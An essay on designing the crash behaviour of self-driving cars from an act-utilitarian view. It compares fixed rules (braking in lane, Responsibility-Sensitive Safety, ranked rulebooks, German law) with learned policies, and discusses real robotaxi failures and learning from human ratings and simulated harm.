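A driver who slows down for every parked van is following a rule. She loses a few seconds each time, but she doesn't have to estimate the chance that someone is standing behind that particular van. Engineers could build a car that follows a short list of rules instead of calculating expected harm. Act utilitarians could support this design. They have often recommended rules, and some of their reasons apply to cars.

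### Rules of thumb and two levels of thinking

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, a well-known defender of act utilitarianism, regarded moral rules as rules of thumb. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he imagines a rule that leads to the best results in 99% of cases. Someone who has no time to think, or who doubts their own impartiality, should follow it, because they will usually do better that way than by calculating. But Smart thinks it would be monstrous to follow the rule if they have worked out the consequences, trust their working, and know that breaking it would do more good. He suggests that doing so is superstitious "rule-worship".

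A planner can be biased even though it has no self-interest. Suppose that braking in lane has an expected harm of 0.10, and that each of a hundred possible swerves has a true expected harm of 0.13. The planner's estimate for braking is accurate, but its estimates for the swerves have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the hundred estimates will typically be about 0.08, so the planner will swerve and do more harm than if it had never considered swerving. Searching for the lowest estimate tends to find the option whose harm the planner has most underestimated. A rule against swerving prevents this mistake, as would correcting the estimates if engineers knew how large the errors were.

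R. M. Hare developed the case for rules further in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguishes an intuitive level of thinking, at which people follow rules simple enough to learn and apply quickly, from a critical level, at which they work out what would do the most good. His imaginary "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, so he needs no rules, while his "prole" cannot think critically and always needs them. Everyone is a mixture of the two. Hare wants people to choose their everyday rules by critical thinking, preferably at leisure, and to return to it when two rules conflict or a case is so unusual that the rules may not suit it.

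The philosopher David McNaughton objected that nobody can keep the two levels apart, because a person who knows that his rules are only useful devices will not feel bound by them. Hare replied that he did so himself. The objection matters less for a car, because engineers can spend months on the critical thinking, with the help of crash records and simulators, and the car can apply the results. But the engineers are not available when rules conflict or an unusual case arises on the road, so a car that can only follow rules will have to act without critical thinking.

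### Braking in lane

The simplest candidate rule is to brake as hard as possible and stay in lane. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that this is always the least risky choice when both braking and swerving would end in a collision and no other vehicle is involved.

Davnall's argument starts from the tyres, which supply all the force for both braking and steering. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, but only up to a limit. Braking and steering share this limited grip, so a car that swerves must brake less hard or it will skid. If it brakes less hard, it will be going faster when it hits something. If it skids, its movement becomes hard to predict and it may spin, so that the collision is no longer the frontal one its designers prepared for. According to figures Davnall cites, a car occupant's risk of death in a 30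 mph (48 km/h) impact is 3% if the impact is frontal and 25% if the car is struck from the side.

The effect on the van example is large. On a dry road the tyres can accelerate or brake the car at up to 8 m/s² in total. Braking and steering act at right angles, so the squares of the two accelerations can add up to at most 8². A car that steers at 3.7 m/s² can therefore still brake at about 7.1 m/s². This steering moves the car just 1.6 m to the left by the time it reaches the pedestrian, and it arrives at about 26 km/h instead of the 21 km/h it would reach by braking alone.

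The earlier comparison, in which steering had 0.005 less expected harm than braking, assumed the same impact speed for both options. At the higher speed that results from steering, the same harm curve gives about 0.17 for hitting the pedestrian and 0.64 for hitting the cyclist. The expected harm of steering is then 0.20 × 0.17 + 0.15 × 0.64, or about 0.13, compared with 0.10 for braking. The simple rule was therefore right, and the earlier calculation contradicted it only because it left out the tyres' effect on impact speed.

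The rule also needs very little information. Davnall points out that a car cannot see how many people are standing behind the front row of a crowd, how frail they are, or which way they will jump when it swerves at them. Other road users expect a car to brake in a straight line, so they have a better chance of getting out of the way when it does.

But "always" is too strong. Without the cyclist, steering would have an expected harm of only 0.20 × 0.17, or about 0.03, and braking in lane would have three times as much. Davnall considers a similar case, in which an empty car on a flat, straight road could swerve onto a flat verge to miss a pedestrian. She says the car must first be sure that the grip is consistent and that the verge hides no bumps or ditches. This requires too much certainty. Braking is certain to hit the pedestrian and nobody is in the car, so a good chance of missing the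 pedestrian would be enough to justify the swerve.

Davnall is more cautious when other vehicles are involved. If a lorry is heading straight for the car, braking does little to soften the collision. If the sudden obstacle is a loose tarpaulin and a lorry is following too closely, hard braking may cause the only serious crash. She still thinks an emergency stop is a good enough policy to consider, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

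### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Braking in lane is a rule for the last second. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose rules for the whole journey, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model turns five pieces of common sense into mathematics:

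1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave enough room when moving into someone else's path.
3. Don't insist on right of way when another road user fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever that is possible without causing a different one.

For the first rule, the car must keep far enough back to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes hard. The smallest safe distance is

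d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the one in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the most that the car behind might accelerate before it responds. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

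Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 m. If the car behind is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², the distance falls to about 14 m. If it must allow for the car in front stopping instantly, as if it had hit a wall, the distance rises to 35 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because overcautious ones would bring traffic to a halt and optimistic ones would allow crashes.

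They prove that there will be no collisions if every road user keeps to the assumptions and responds properly whenever a distance becomes unsafe. The rules also save computing time. The car calculates a separate limit on its own movement for each other road user and obeys the strictest, so with ten road users it does ten calculations instead of evaluating a million joint futures.

In the van example, the rules help most before the pedestrian appears, because the fourth rule gives the car a reason to slow down beside a parked van. Once she steps out, the car must brake. It may also steer left, but only if it keeps a safe distance from everyone else, including the cyclist. The formulas for safe distance don't account for how badly anyone would be hurt, so the rules forbid a swerve that puts the cyclist in slight danger even when it would save the pedestrian's life.

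This is deliberate, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to guarantee that the car never causes a crash, whereas an act utilitarian cares how much harm results, whoever causes it. The two aims usually lead to the same choices, since a fleet that causes no crashes will prevent a great deal of harm. They lead to different choices when someone else has already made a mistake and the car can choose who is harmed.

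### Ranked rulebooks and duties under traffic law

A set of rules needs a way to settle conflicts between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule has a score for how badly a trajectory breaks it. The score for a speed limit might be the time the car spends above the limit, and the score for harming people might be the kinetic energy a collision transfers to them. A rulebook ranks the rules, so that doing better on a higher-ranked rule outweighs doing worse on any rule ranked below it.

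This avoids a common weakness of rules, that they can leave a car with no permitted option. Every trajectory has a score on every rule, so the car can always pick one that breaks the least important rules by the smallest amount. A rulebook also doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. A national regulator could set the main priorities and let the manufacturer decide how much room to leave around a parked car.

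Censi and colleagues give two examples that resemble the van example. In the first, a car cannot stop before an obstacle but can miss it by crossing a double line. Avoiding collisions ranks above not crossing the line, so the car crosses. In the second, a vehicle is oncoming on the other side. They split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that would not, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

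In the van example, the car would be at fault if it hit the cyclist in her own lane. If it would not be at fault for hitting the pedestrian, the car brakes in lane under the second rulebook, which is also the better choice on the corrected figures. But the ranking is strict, so the car would also brake in lane if three children had run out and the alternative was to scrape the side of an oncoming van. An act utilitarian would scrape the van. Censi and colleagues say their examples are illustrations, not the exact rules their cars used.

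Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, and his colleagues derive a similar policy from existing traffic law. Road users owe one another duties, such as giving way and keeping to their own lane. If someone breaks a duty and risks a collision with the car, the car should avoid the collision if possible, and it may cross a double line to do so. But it may not breach a duty to a third person to avoid the collision. On this view, the car has a duty to stay out of the cyclist's lane, so it must brake for the pedestrian.

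An act utilitarian would respect these duties only for their effects, such as letting cyclists trust that cars will stay in their lane. The proposal is also practical, because a car can check who has right of way much more easily than it can judge who is morally to blame.

### What the law settles

Germany's Ethics Commission doubted in rule 8 that anyone could standardise decisions between one life and another, but in rule 9 it banned any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and said that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Kirchmair shows that the members could not agree on the reasons for rule 9. In one passage they rely on a court judgment about shooting down a hijacked airliner, which held that the state may not use innocent people as mere instruments to save others. In another, they observe that nobody knows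 in advance who will be in which crash, so software that keeps the number of victims low may reduce the risk to everyone equally, including those it later harms. They then decline to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

The second passage is close to a utilitarian argument for a rule. If a cyclist were choosing between two kinds of software for all the cars in her city, without knowing which crashes would happen, she would have a good reason to choose the kind that hurts fewer people.

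The German Act of 2021 adopted only part of this. An automated car must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. When every option threatens human life, it must not weight people by personal characteristics. Kirchmair points out that the Act neither forbids offsetting victims against one another nor requires the car to save as many as possible. A decree of 2022 adds that the car must not prioritise protecting its occupants over protecting people outside.

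These rules don't determine whether the car should choose option A or B. Both options endanger a person, the occupant is safe either way, and the comparison doesn't involve age or sex. A planner that minimised expected harm without using personal traits would probably comply, and so would one that always braked in its lane. Kirchmair thinks that the law leaves manufacturers too much freedom and that rules for software need to include numbers.

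Other current rules are no more specific. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles also bars them from weighting people by personal characteristics or putting their occupants first. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, much like the fifth rule of RSS. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government expects to implement fully in late 2027, sets the general standard of a careful and competent human driver and has no rule about whom to hit.

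### Whether a well-built car ever meets the dilemma

Many people in the industry think these rules address a problem their cars will never have. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, says journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers don't, because the whole point of the design is to keep the car from ever getting into such a situation. He says that the car, unlike a human driver, never reacts too late.

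Twohig wants to avoid what Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined as an inevitable collision state, in which a robot will hit something whatever it does next. The car in the van example is close to such a state. On a dry road at 50 km/h, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to engage, it needs about 16 m to stop. If it uses all its grip for steering, it needs about 13 m to move 1.6 m sideways. If a pedestrian is standing still 14 m ahead, the car can therefore miss her only by steering, and only if the next lane is empty. If she is less than 13 m ahead, it cannot miss her.

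Twohig is right that a car can do a lot to avoid such states. The table gives the highest speed, rounded down, at which the car in the van example would stop short of the pedestrian.

| Distance at which she steps out | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 45 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 10 m | 37 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 5 m | 24 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 2 m | 13 km/h | 11 km/h |

On a dry road, slowing by 5 km/h would have prevented the crash, which is better than any choice between the pedestrian and the cyclist. But someone could step out less than 14 m away. The car would have to pass every parked vehicle at the speed of a slow cyclist to guarantee that it could stop for someone 2 m ahead.

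Staying out of trouble also depends on what other vehicles do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who also worked in the industry, give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. They say that avoiding all such situations would mean staying in the parking lot. The Commission likewise accepts in the introduction to its report (reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Ethics commission*) that cars that never crash may exist one day, but not with the technology and mixed traffic of the time. It concludes that somebody has to make decisions when writing the software.

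Gerdes makes the same point more simply. A car that faces the dilemma will do something even if engineers refuse to discuss it. If nobody has decided what it should do, its behaviour will follow from settings that engineers chose for other reasons, such as a penalty for leaving the lane.

### When rules conflict, run out or misfire

Traffic law works for human drivers partly because they know when to break it. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, give the example of a driver who edges past a red light to let an ambulance through. British law, like that of many countries, relies on phrases such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration", which leave the driver to judge what a situation requires. A car cannot follow such phrases until someone makes them more exact. Reed and colleagues argue that nobody can write an explicit rule for every situation, because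 weather, traffic and other people's behaviour vary too much.

Strictly obeying the rules can be dangerous. Reed and colleagues cite a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggests that one reason was where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions. The drivers behind were legally at fault, but they had expected the car ahead to drive as people do.

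The most serious known failure of a rule was in the Cruise crash of October 2023, when a robotaxi hit and then dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Cruise's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, published an investigation in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The robotaxi braked too late to make much difference and hit her at about 19 mph (30 km/h). It stopped, then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it and reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

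The car was following a reasonable rule. A car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor bump may cause a second crash, so Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some kinds of collision and to stay put after others. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although a side camera still showed her feet and lower legs. The car stopped because a wheel was turning at an unexpected speed, which the software classified as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

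A calculation of expected harm could have failed in the same way if it had left the woman out. But a planner that assigned even a 1% chance to her being under the car would probably have stayed where it was. If dragging someone has a harm of 0.5, that chance gives an expected harm of 0.005, far more than the likely harm of blocking a city street for a few minutes. The rule could not account for a small chance of something terrible because it depended on a single classification of the impact.

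Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after more kinds of collision. UN Regulation 157 is stricter and requires a car to come to a standstill after any collision it can detect. That rule would have kept the robotaxi from driving on. It would be a bad rule for a car that another driver had bumped onto a level crossing, because that car ought to keep moving.

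Several failures in 2025 and 2026 involved rules that the designers knew about. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from the angle at which it approached. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December. The rule has hardly any exceptions, and an act utilitarian would accept it, but the cars did not reliably recognise when it applied.

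On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars follow a rule that treats a dead traffic light as a stop sign in every direction, and according to Waymo they handled more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars also sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm what their sensors detect, and so many requests arrived together that the answers came late. Cars stood in junctions, blocking traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. Requesting help is a sensible rule for one car at one broken light, but it failed here because hundreds of cars followed it at the same time.

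Emergency scenes also cause trouble because engineers are likely to think of a rule for a particular kind only after a car has mishandled one. In late 2025 a Waymo car in Los Angeles drove through an armed police stop while a suspect lay on the ground nearby. A human driver would have recognised the danger from the flashing lights, shouting and drawn guns, and turned round without consulting any traffic rule.

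These cases show that Pence's complaint about lists of answers applies to rules as well. Rules cover far more situations than a list of crashes does, but the people who write them still have to foresee the kinds of situation in which following them does harm. The cases don't show that calculation would have done better, because in most of them the car had misread the scene, and a planner that weighs harms needs the same facts.

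### How many exceptions to allow

The obvious remedy for a rule that does harm is to add an exception. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that a rule with every useful exception added would require exactly the acts that act utilitarianism requires. If breaking a rule would produce better results than following it in some kind of situation, a version with an exception for that situation would do more good, so a utilitarian should prefer it. The same reasoning applies to every remaining situation in which breaking the rule would be better.

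The rule "brake in lane" would need exceptions. The first is for an empty lane alongside. The next might be for a cyclist who is far enough away, and how far is enough depends on her speed, how wet the road is, and how likely she is to have a child on the back. (In the earlier figures, the chance of a child changed the decision at 1 cyclist in 15.) Each exception needs a threshold, and the right threshold is the point at which steering and braking have the same expected harm. An engineer who got every exception right would therefore have rewritten the expected-harm formula as a set of rules that is much less convenient to use.

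If the rules have no exceptions, they face Smart's objection. A car that always brakes in lane will sometimes hit a pedestrian it could have avoided by moving into a lane that its sensors showed was empty. Someone will then ask the manufacturer why the car followed the rule, and "because it usually works" is a poor answer if the car had enough data to predict that the rule would fail this time.

Defenders of rules reply that exceptions have drawbacks. Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker, two leading rule utilitarians, count the effort of teaching a rule to a whole population among its consequences, and people cannot learn a rule with a thousand exceptions. A computer can easily store that many, but engineers must test each one, other road users must be able to anticipate what the car will do, and every exception adds another way for the software to misclassify the scene. Cruise's cars treated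 collisions differently depending on where the impact was, and the failure came from that distinction.

Reed and colleagues would keep traffic rules but add what they call ethical goal functions, which set how much weight each outcome gets. Governments would choose these weights with advice from the public, and the car would use them when the rules are not enough. This brings back calculation for the hard cases. It also resembles Hare's two levels, except that the car does some of the critical thinking itself.

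A rule can also include a margin instead of a list of exceptions. For example, the car might brake in lane unless steering has less than half the expected harm. With the cyclist in the opposite lane, the expected harm is 0.13 for steering and 0.10 for braking, so the car brakes. Without her, the figure for steering falls to about 0.03, so the car steers. If random errors lower the estimates for a hundred bad swerves to as little as 0.08, the car still brakes, because 0.08 is more than half of 0.10. Cyclists can still expect cars to stay in their lanes almost always.

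With this margin, the car will sometimes brake when steering would have been better. But if its estimates are accurate, the extra expected harm from braking instead of steering is never more than half the expected harm of braking, and engineers can narrow the margin as the estimates improve. Smart could accept braking as a rule of thumb, because the car departs from it when it has strong evidence that steering would do much less harm.

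## Learning the judgement from examples and simulated crashes

An engineer writing a rule has to choose a threshold for every exception or margin, such as how far away a cyclist must be before the car may steer around a pedestrian. A learned policy gets its thresholds from training instead. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the car's sensor data directly to a manoeuvre. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs agree with a teacher's answers over a large set of examples.

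Training also moves the slow work to a time when nobody is in danger. Suppose engineers simulate the van example and test 300 trajectories against 10,000 ways the pedestrian and the cyclist might move. The processor assumed earlier, which does a billion operations a second, would take about nine seconds to find the trajectory with the lowest average harm. That is too slow for an emergency, but 100 such processors could work through a million scenes in about a day. The engineers then train a network to predict the recorded answer directly from the scene. A network with 10 million weights needs about 20 million operations per answer, which take 20 milliseconds on the same processor, whether the street is empty or crowded.

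The hardness results still apply to a trained network, because it only approximates the answers a slower computation would give, and each mistake adds regret. The network also learns any errors in its training signal, which can come from human driving, human ratings of outcomes, or a harm score in a simulator.

### Copying human drivers

The cheapest way to train a network to drive is with recordings of people driving. In this method, called behaviour cloning, the network receives what the driver saw and learns to do what the driver did. It can pick up habits that nobody has written down as rules, such as how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist.

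Recordings are a much worse guide to the last second before a crash. In the van example, a perfect copy of a surprised human driver would hit the pedestrian before it began to brake. Copying can also produce a manoeuvre that no driver chose. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to stay close to their paths on average will steer down the middle, towards the obstacle. Newer networks avoid this by producing several separate paths.

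In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo's researchers found that imitating human drivers was not enough to handle complex situations, even with 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. They had to add invented examples in which the car had drifted off course, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

A network may also copy behaviour that drivers themselves would not defend. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software could let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla's engineers had programmed this deliberately, but a network could learn the same habit from recordings of ordinary traffic. Such recordings also contain errors like those Sütfeld and colleagues' participants made under time pressure, and these are not labelled as mistakes.

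Engineers can select good drivers and delete bad examples, but they need a standard for deciding which manoeuvres were good. An act utilitarian can't get that standard from the recordings, because they contain the driver's choice and usually nothing about how likely or how bad the outcomes of the alternatives were.

### Asking people to judge crashes at leisure

Goodall proposed in 2014 that people should teach the car by judging crashes instead of by driving. He thought there was no obvious way to write human morals into software, and suggested three phases, each to begin when the technology was ready:

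1. Engineers give the car rules based on widely shared principles, such as preferring injuries to deaths.
2. A network learns from people who score possible responses to recorded and simulated crashes. They have no time pressure, and the rules from the first phase stay in place as limits.
3. The system explains its decisions in ordinary language, so that people can find mistakes and correct them.

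The second phase addresses a weakness Goodall saw in human drivers, who decide quickly, under great stress and with little planning. Someone with ten minutes to study a crash can consider the cyclist as well as the pedestrian.

Three years later, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built a system that learns from such judgements (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). They used answers from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car with failed brakes should kill. In one example, the choice is between three passengers, including a young girl, and a male athlete crossing on a red light with his dog. They had 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

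The system describes each outcome by a list of features x, such as the number of victims and their ages. Each voter has a list of weights β, one for each feature, and the outcome's value to that voter is the weighted sum β·x plus some random variation. The chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in value into a probability. The software finds the weights that best fit each voter's answers, then averages them over all voters. Noothigattu and colleagues have it do this before the car goes on the road because the car would have only a split second in an emergency. In the car, the software multiplies each outcome's features by the average weights and picks the outcome with the highest total. The researchers prove that, under this model, most common voting rules would accept the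 same outcome, so the car doesn't need to simulate an election. They would use the system only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it.

The software chooses fast enough, but the values it has learned don't measure expected harm. The voters compared outcomes that were certain, while a planner has to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The learned values are unsuitable for this because they reflect how consistently people choose, not how much harm is at stake.

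For example, suppose that a voter prefers a bruise to a broken leg in 99.9% of answers, and a broken leg to a death just as often. The model then puts the value of a broken leg exactly halfway between the values of a bruise and a death. To avoid a certain broken leg, a planner that used these values would accept an almost 50% chance of killing somebody if the only other possible outcome was a bruise. Noothigattu and colleagues point out this problem in a study of kidney patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, that doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable.

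Popular choices may also be wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this approach uses survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) similarly contrasts the utilities inferred from people's answers with classical utilitarianism, which requires the greatest total net expected utility. An act utilitarian has to agree with both papers, because a majority can be mistaken about what does the most good.

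Averaging can cancel out individual mistakes, which is the defenders' best argument, but it can't cancel out mistakes or values that most people share. In a study reported by NC State (2025), people rating everyday traffic decisions gave weight to the deed as well as its consequences. The researchers found no sign that participants' own ethical leanings, including utilitarian ones, changed these weights. Recruiting only utilitarian raters might therefore not produce utilitarian ratings.

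Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses a population of two groups with different preferences. Even when everyone answers honestly, the smaller group wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases. If both groups answer strategically and their answers settle into a stable pattern, the larger group wins every disputed case.

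Human ratings can pull a policy far from utilitarian choices, as in *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios in which braking was not enough and the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes. A separate network learned to predict their preferences and supplied most of the reward for training the policy. The policy picked the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the ratings and trained it directly on the simulator's reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

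Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and that the policy learned this preference faithfully, but the experiment is weak evidence for that. The policy never swerved left, although this was the right answer in half the scenarios, and a preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain why it would avoid one side of the road. The researchers also describe the second network as overfitting to noise in the ratings, which suggests that it learned the two raters' preferences inaccurately.

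An act utilitarian could still use ratings if engineers asked people only how bad each injury is, as health economists do. The car would then take the severities from these ratings and the probabilities from its sensors and prediction model.

### A harm score in the simulator

In a simulator, a program can learn from the harm score itself. It tries manoeuvres and gradually favours those that score well, which is called reinforcement learning. Li and Okhrin trained their program, EthicAR, this way, using the harm score from the Munich planner.

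The network chooses a speed, a sideways position and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. Conventional software then draws a smooth curve to that target and steers the car along it. The network also has a memory of recent moments, so it can learn that someone who has been speeding up will probably continue.

EthicAR keeps two separate accounts. The first is a reward for ordinary driving, with points for making progress and staying near the desired speed, and deductions for jerky movement. Reaching the destination earns 25 points. Hitting a vehicle costs 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15. The second account is the ethical cost, which comes from the Munich terms. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected total cost stays below a limit η. To do this, the program solves

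max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

where π is the policy, J(π) its expected reward and D(π) its expected cost. The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it works like a price on risk. If the policy's cost is above the limit, λ rises, and risky driving loses more points. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls towards zero.

Dangerous moments are rare even in the simulator, so the cost is close to zero at most steps. The program therefore stores its experiences and trains more often on those where the reward or cost differed most from its prediction. If it predicted no risk and then nearly hit a cyclist, it will train on that moment many times.

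In the August 2025 version of the paper, Li and Okhrin trained the program on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in six US cities, and tested it on 75 others. (In November they revised the paper and renamed it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*.) They compared EthicAR with versions that lacked one of its parts, and with a "selfish" version whose cost included only the car's own risk. The August results with the strictest limit, 0.6, were:

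| Program | Average risk to others | Average risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| No memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| No extra replay of dangerous moments | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.029 |

EthicAR cut the risk to others by about 80% compared with the program that had no ethical cost. In one scene it stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with queueing traffic opposite, while the other programs tried to overtake. In another, a vehicle without right of way turned into its path. EthicAR let the vehicle in, while two of the other programs crashed.

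Li and Okhrin also say that protecting others made the car itself safer than selfish driving did. That was true at two of the three limits they tried, but at the loosest one the selfish car's own risk was lower, 0.025 against 0.031. The results varied a lot within each group, so small differences like these may be due to chance.

To calculate the cost, the simulator needed everyone's future path. A prediction model supplied the paths of vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used the paths that people had really taken, with some random noise added. A real car wouldn't have this information, but using it matters less in training than it would in a planner, because the policy's input is only the current scene. If half the pedestrians in scenes like the van example freeze and half run on, the input doesn't show which will happen, so the policy must learn the manoeuvre with the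 best average result. This requires many similar scenes, and 1,300 recordings won't contain many people stepping out from behind vans. The recorded paths also don't respond to the simulated car, so a pedestrian can't jump back when it comes too close.

Unlike the Munich planner, none of the programs in the comparison weighed harms at the moment of decision. The results show that training can reduce measured risk, but not how closely the fast answers match those of a slow, careful calculation.

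### Is a limit on risk the same as maximising welfare?

An act utilitarian would object to this limit for the same reason as to the Munich planner's cap, because she weighs harm against the benefits of travel. Suppose three policies have the following scores (all illustrative):

| Policy | Driving reward | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 19 | 0.59 |
| Slow | 17 | 0.20 |

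With a limit of 0.6, training selects the moderate policy. That policy is best only if a unit of cost is as bad as losing between about 3.2 and 5.1 points of reward. If a unit of cost is as bad as losing 10 points, the slow policy is best, with 15 points left after subtracting the cost, compared with 13.1 for the moderate policy and 11 for the fast one. If it is only as bad as losing one point, the fast policy is best.

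The limit therefore implicitly sets a trade-off between harm and travel, given by the final value of λ. Nobody chose that value because it was the right trade-off. It is whatever value makes the policy just meet the limit, so the same limit would give risk a large weight in a dangerous city and might give it none in a quiet one. Once a policy's harm is below the limit, training does not reward reducing it further, except where the driving reward happens to favour the same behaviour.

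An act utilitarian should still like one feature of the method. The limit applies to the average over all drives, and λ is the same in every scene, so the car can take a little more risk where slowing down would have large disadvantages and a little less where it would have small ones. A separate cap on every manoeuvre would prevent that. Engineers could get closer to act utilitarianism by fixing λ at a value they can defend, dropping the limit, and defining the cost function as total harm alone.

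### Driving models that reason in words

Since about 2024, several companies have built driving programs around models that handle both images and language. Such a model may write a short description of the scene and the reason for a manoeuvre before it produces a trajectory. Because it was trained on text and pictures about much more than driving, it may recognise things that are rare in road recordings. In December 2025 Waymo described a system with a fast part that reacts to the sensors and a language-based part for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. If the next lane is free, a program that only looks for obstacles would drive past the fire, while the language model can recommend another route.

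These models would probably have helped with some of the failures that rules caused, such as driving through an armed police stop. They could also help in the example of the ball that rolls out from behind a parked van. The ball is harmless, but a model trained on text about children could predict that a child may follow it.

The model takes time to write because it produces words one after another. *DriveVLM* (2024), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, reports an average of 410 milliseconds on a car's computer and pairs the model with a faster conventional planner. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 milliseconds, including a short written explanation. The van example allows at most 0.4 seconds to decide whether to swerve, so the first model would be too late and the second would have time for perhaps three attempts, provided the car was already braking.

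Nvidia's researchers also found that reasoning improved planning accuracy by up to 12% in difficult cases, compared with a version that produced only trajectories. They measured accuracy as closeness to the path that a human driver took, so this result shows better imitation. In simulation, the car had at least a quarter fewer close encounters, which is more relevant to harm. The model didn't weigh injuries against one another in either case. "Brake for the pedestrian because a cyclist is approaching" is a sensible explanation, but it doesn't include the chance of hitting the cyclist, which could be 5% or 25%.

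Tests of moral choices in traffic have mostly used general chatbots. Kazuhiro Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024) tested four of them on Moral Machine dilemmas. Like people, they generally preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but some had much stronger preferences than people do. A 2025 follow-up on 52 models found that larger ones tended to be closer to human answers, though newer versions were not always closer than older ones. Both studies used written questions that stated the outcomes as certain, and a model may choose differently when driving a car.

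### Rare crashes, wrong scores and unfamiliar streets

Crashes, where the moral question arises, are the hardest part of driving to learn from examples because they are so rare. According to Goodall's paper, vehicles in the United States crash about once every 160,000 miles. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo's researchers used more than 100,000 miles of city driving, which at that rate would include less than one crash. They combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation, and the resulting policy failed 38% less often in the hardest scenarios than one trained by imitation alone.

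Simulation and replay are therefore a good way to deal with the rarity of crashes, as the EthicAR results also suggest. But replay can only repeat what the simulator contains. If simulated pedestrians always keep running and real ones often freeze, the policy will learn to swerve the wrong way, even after a million simulated crashes.

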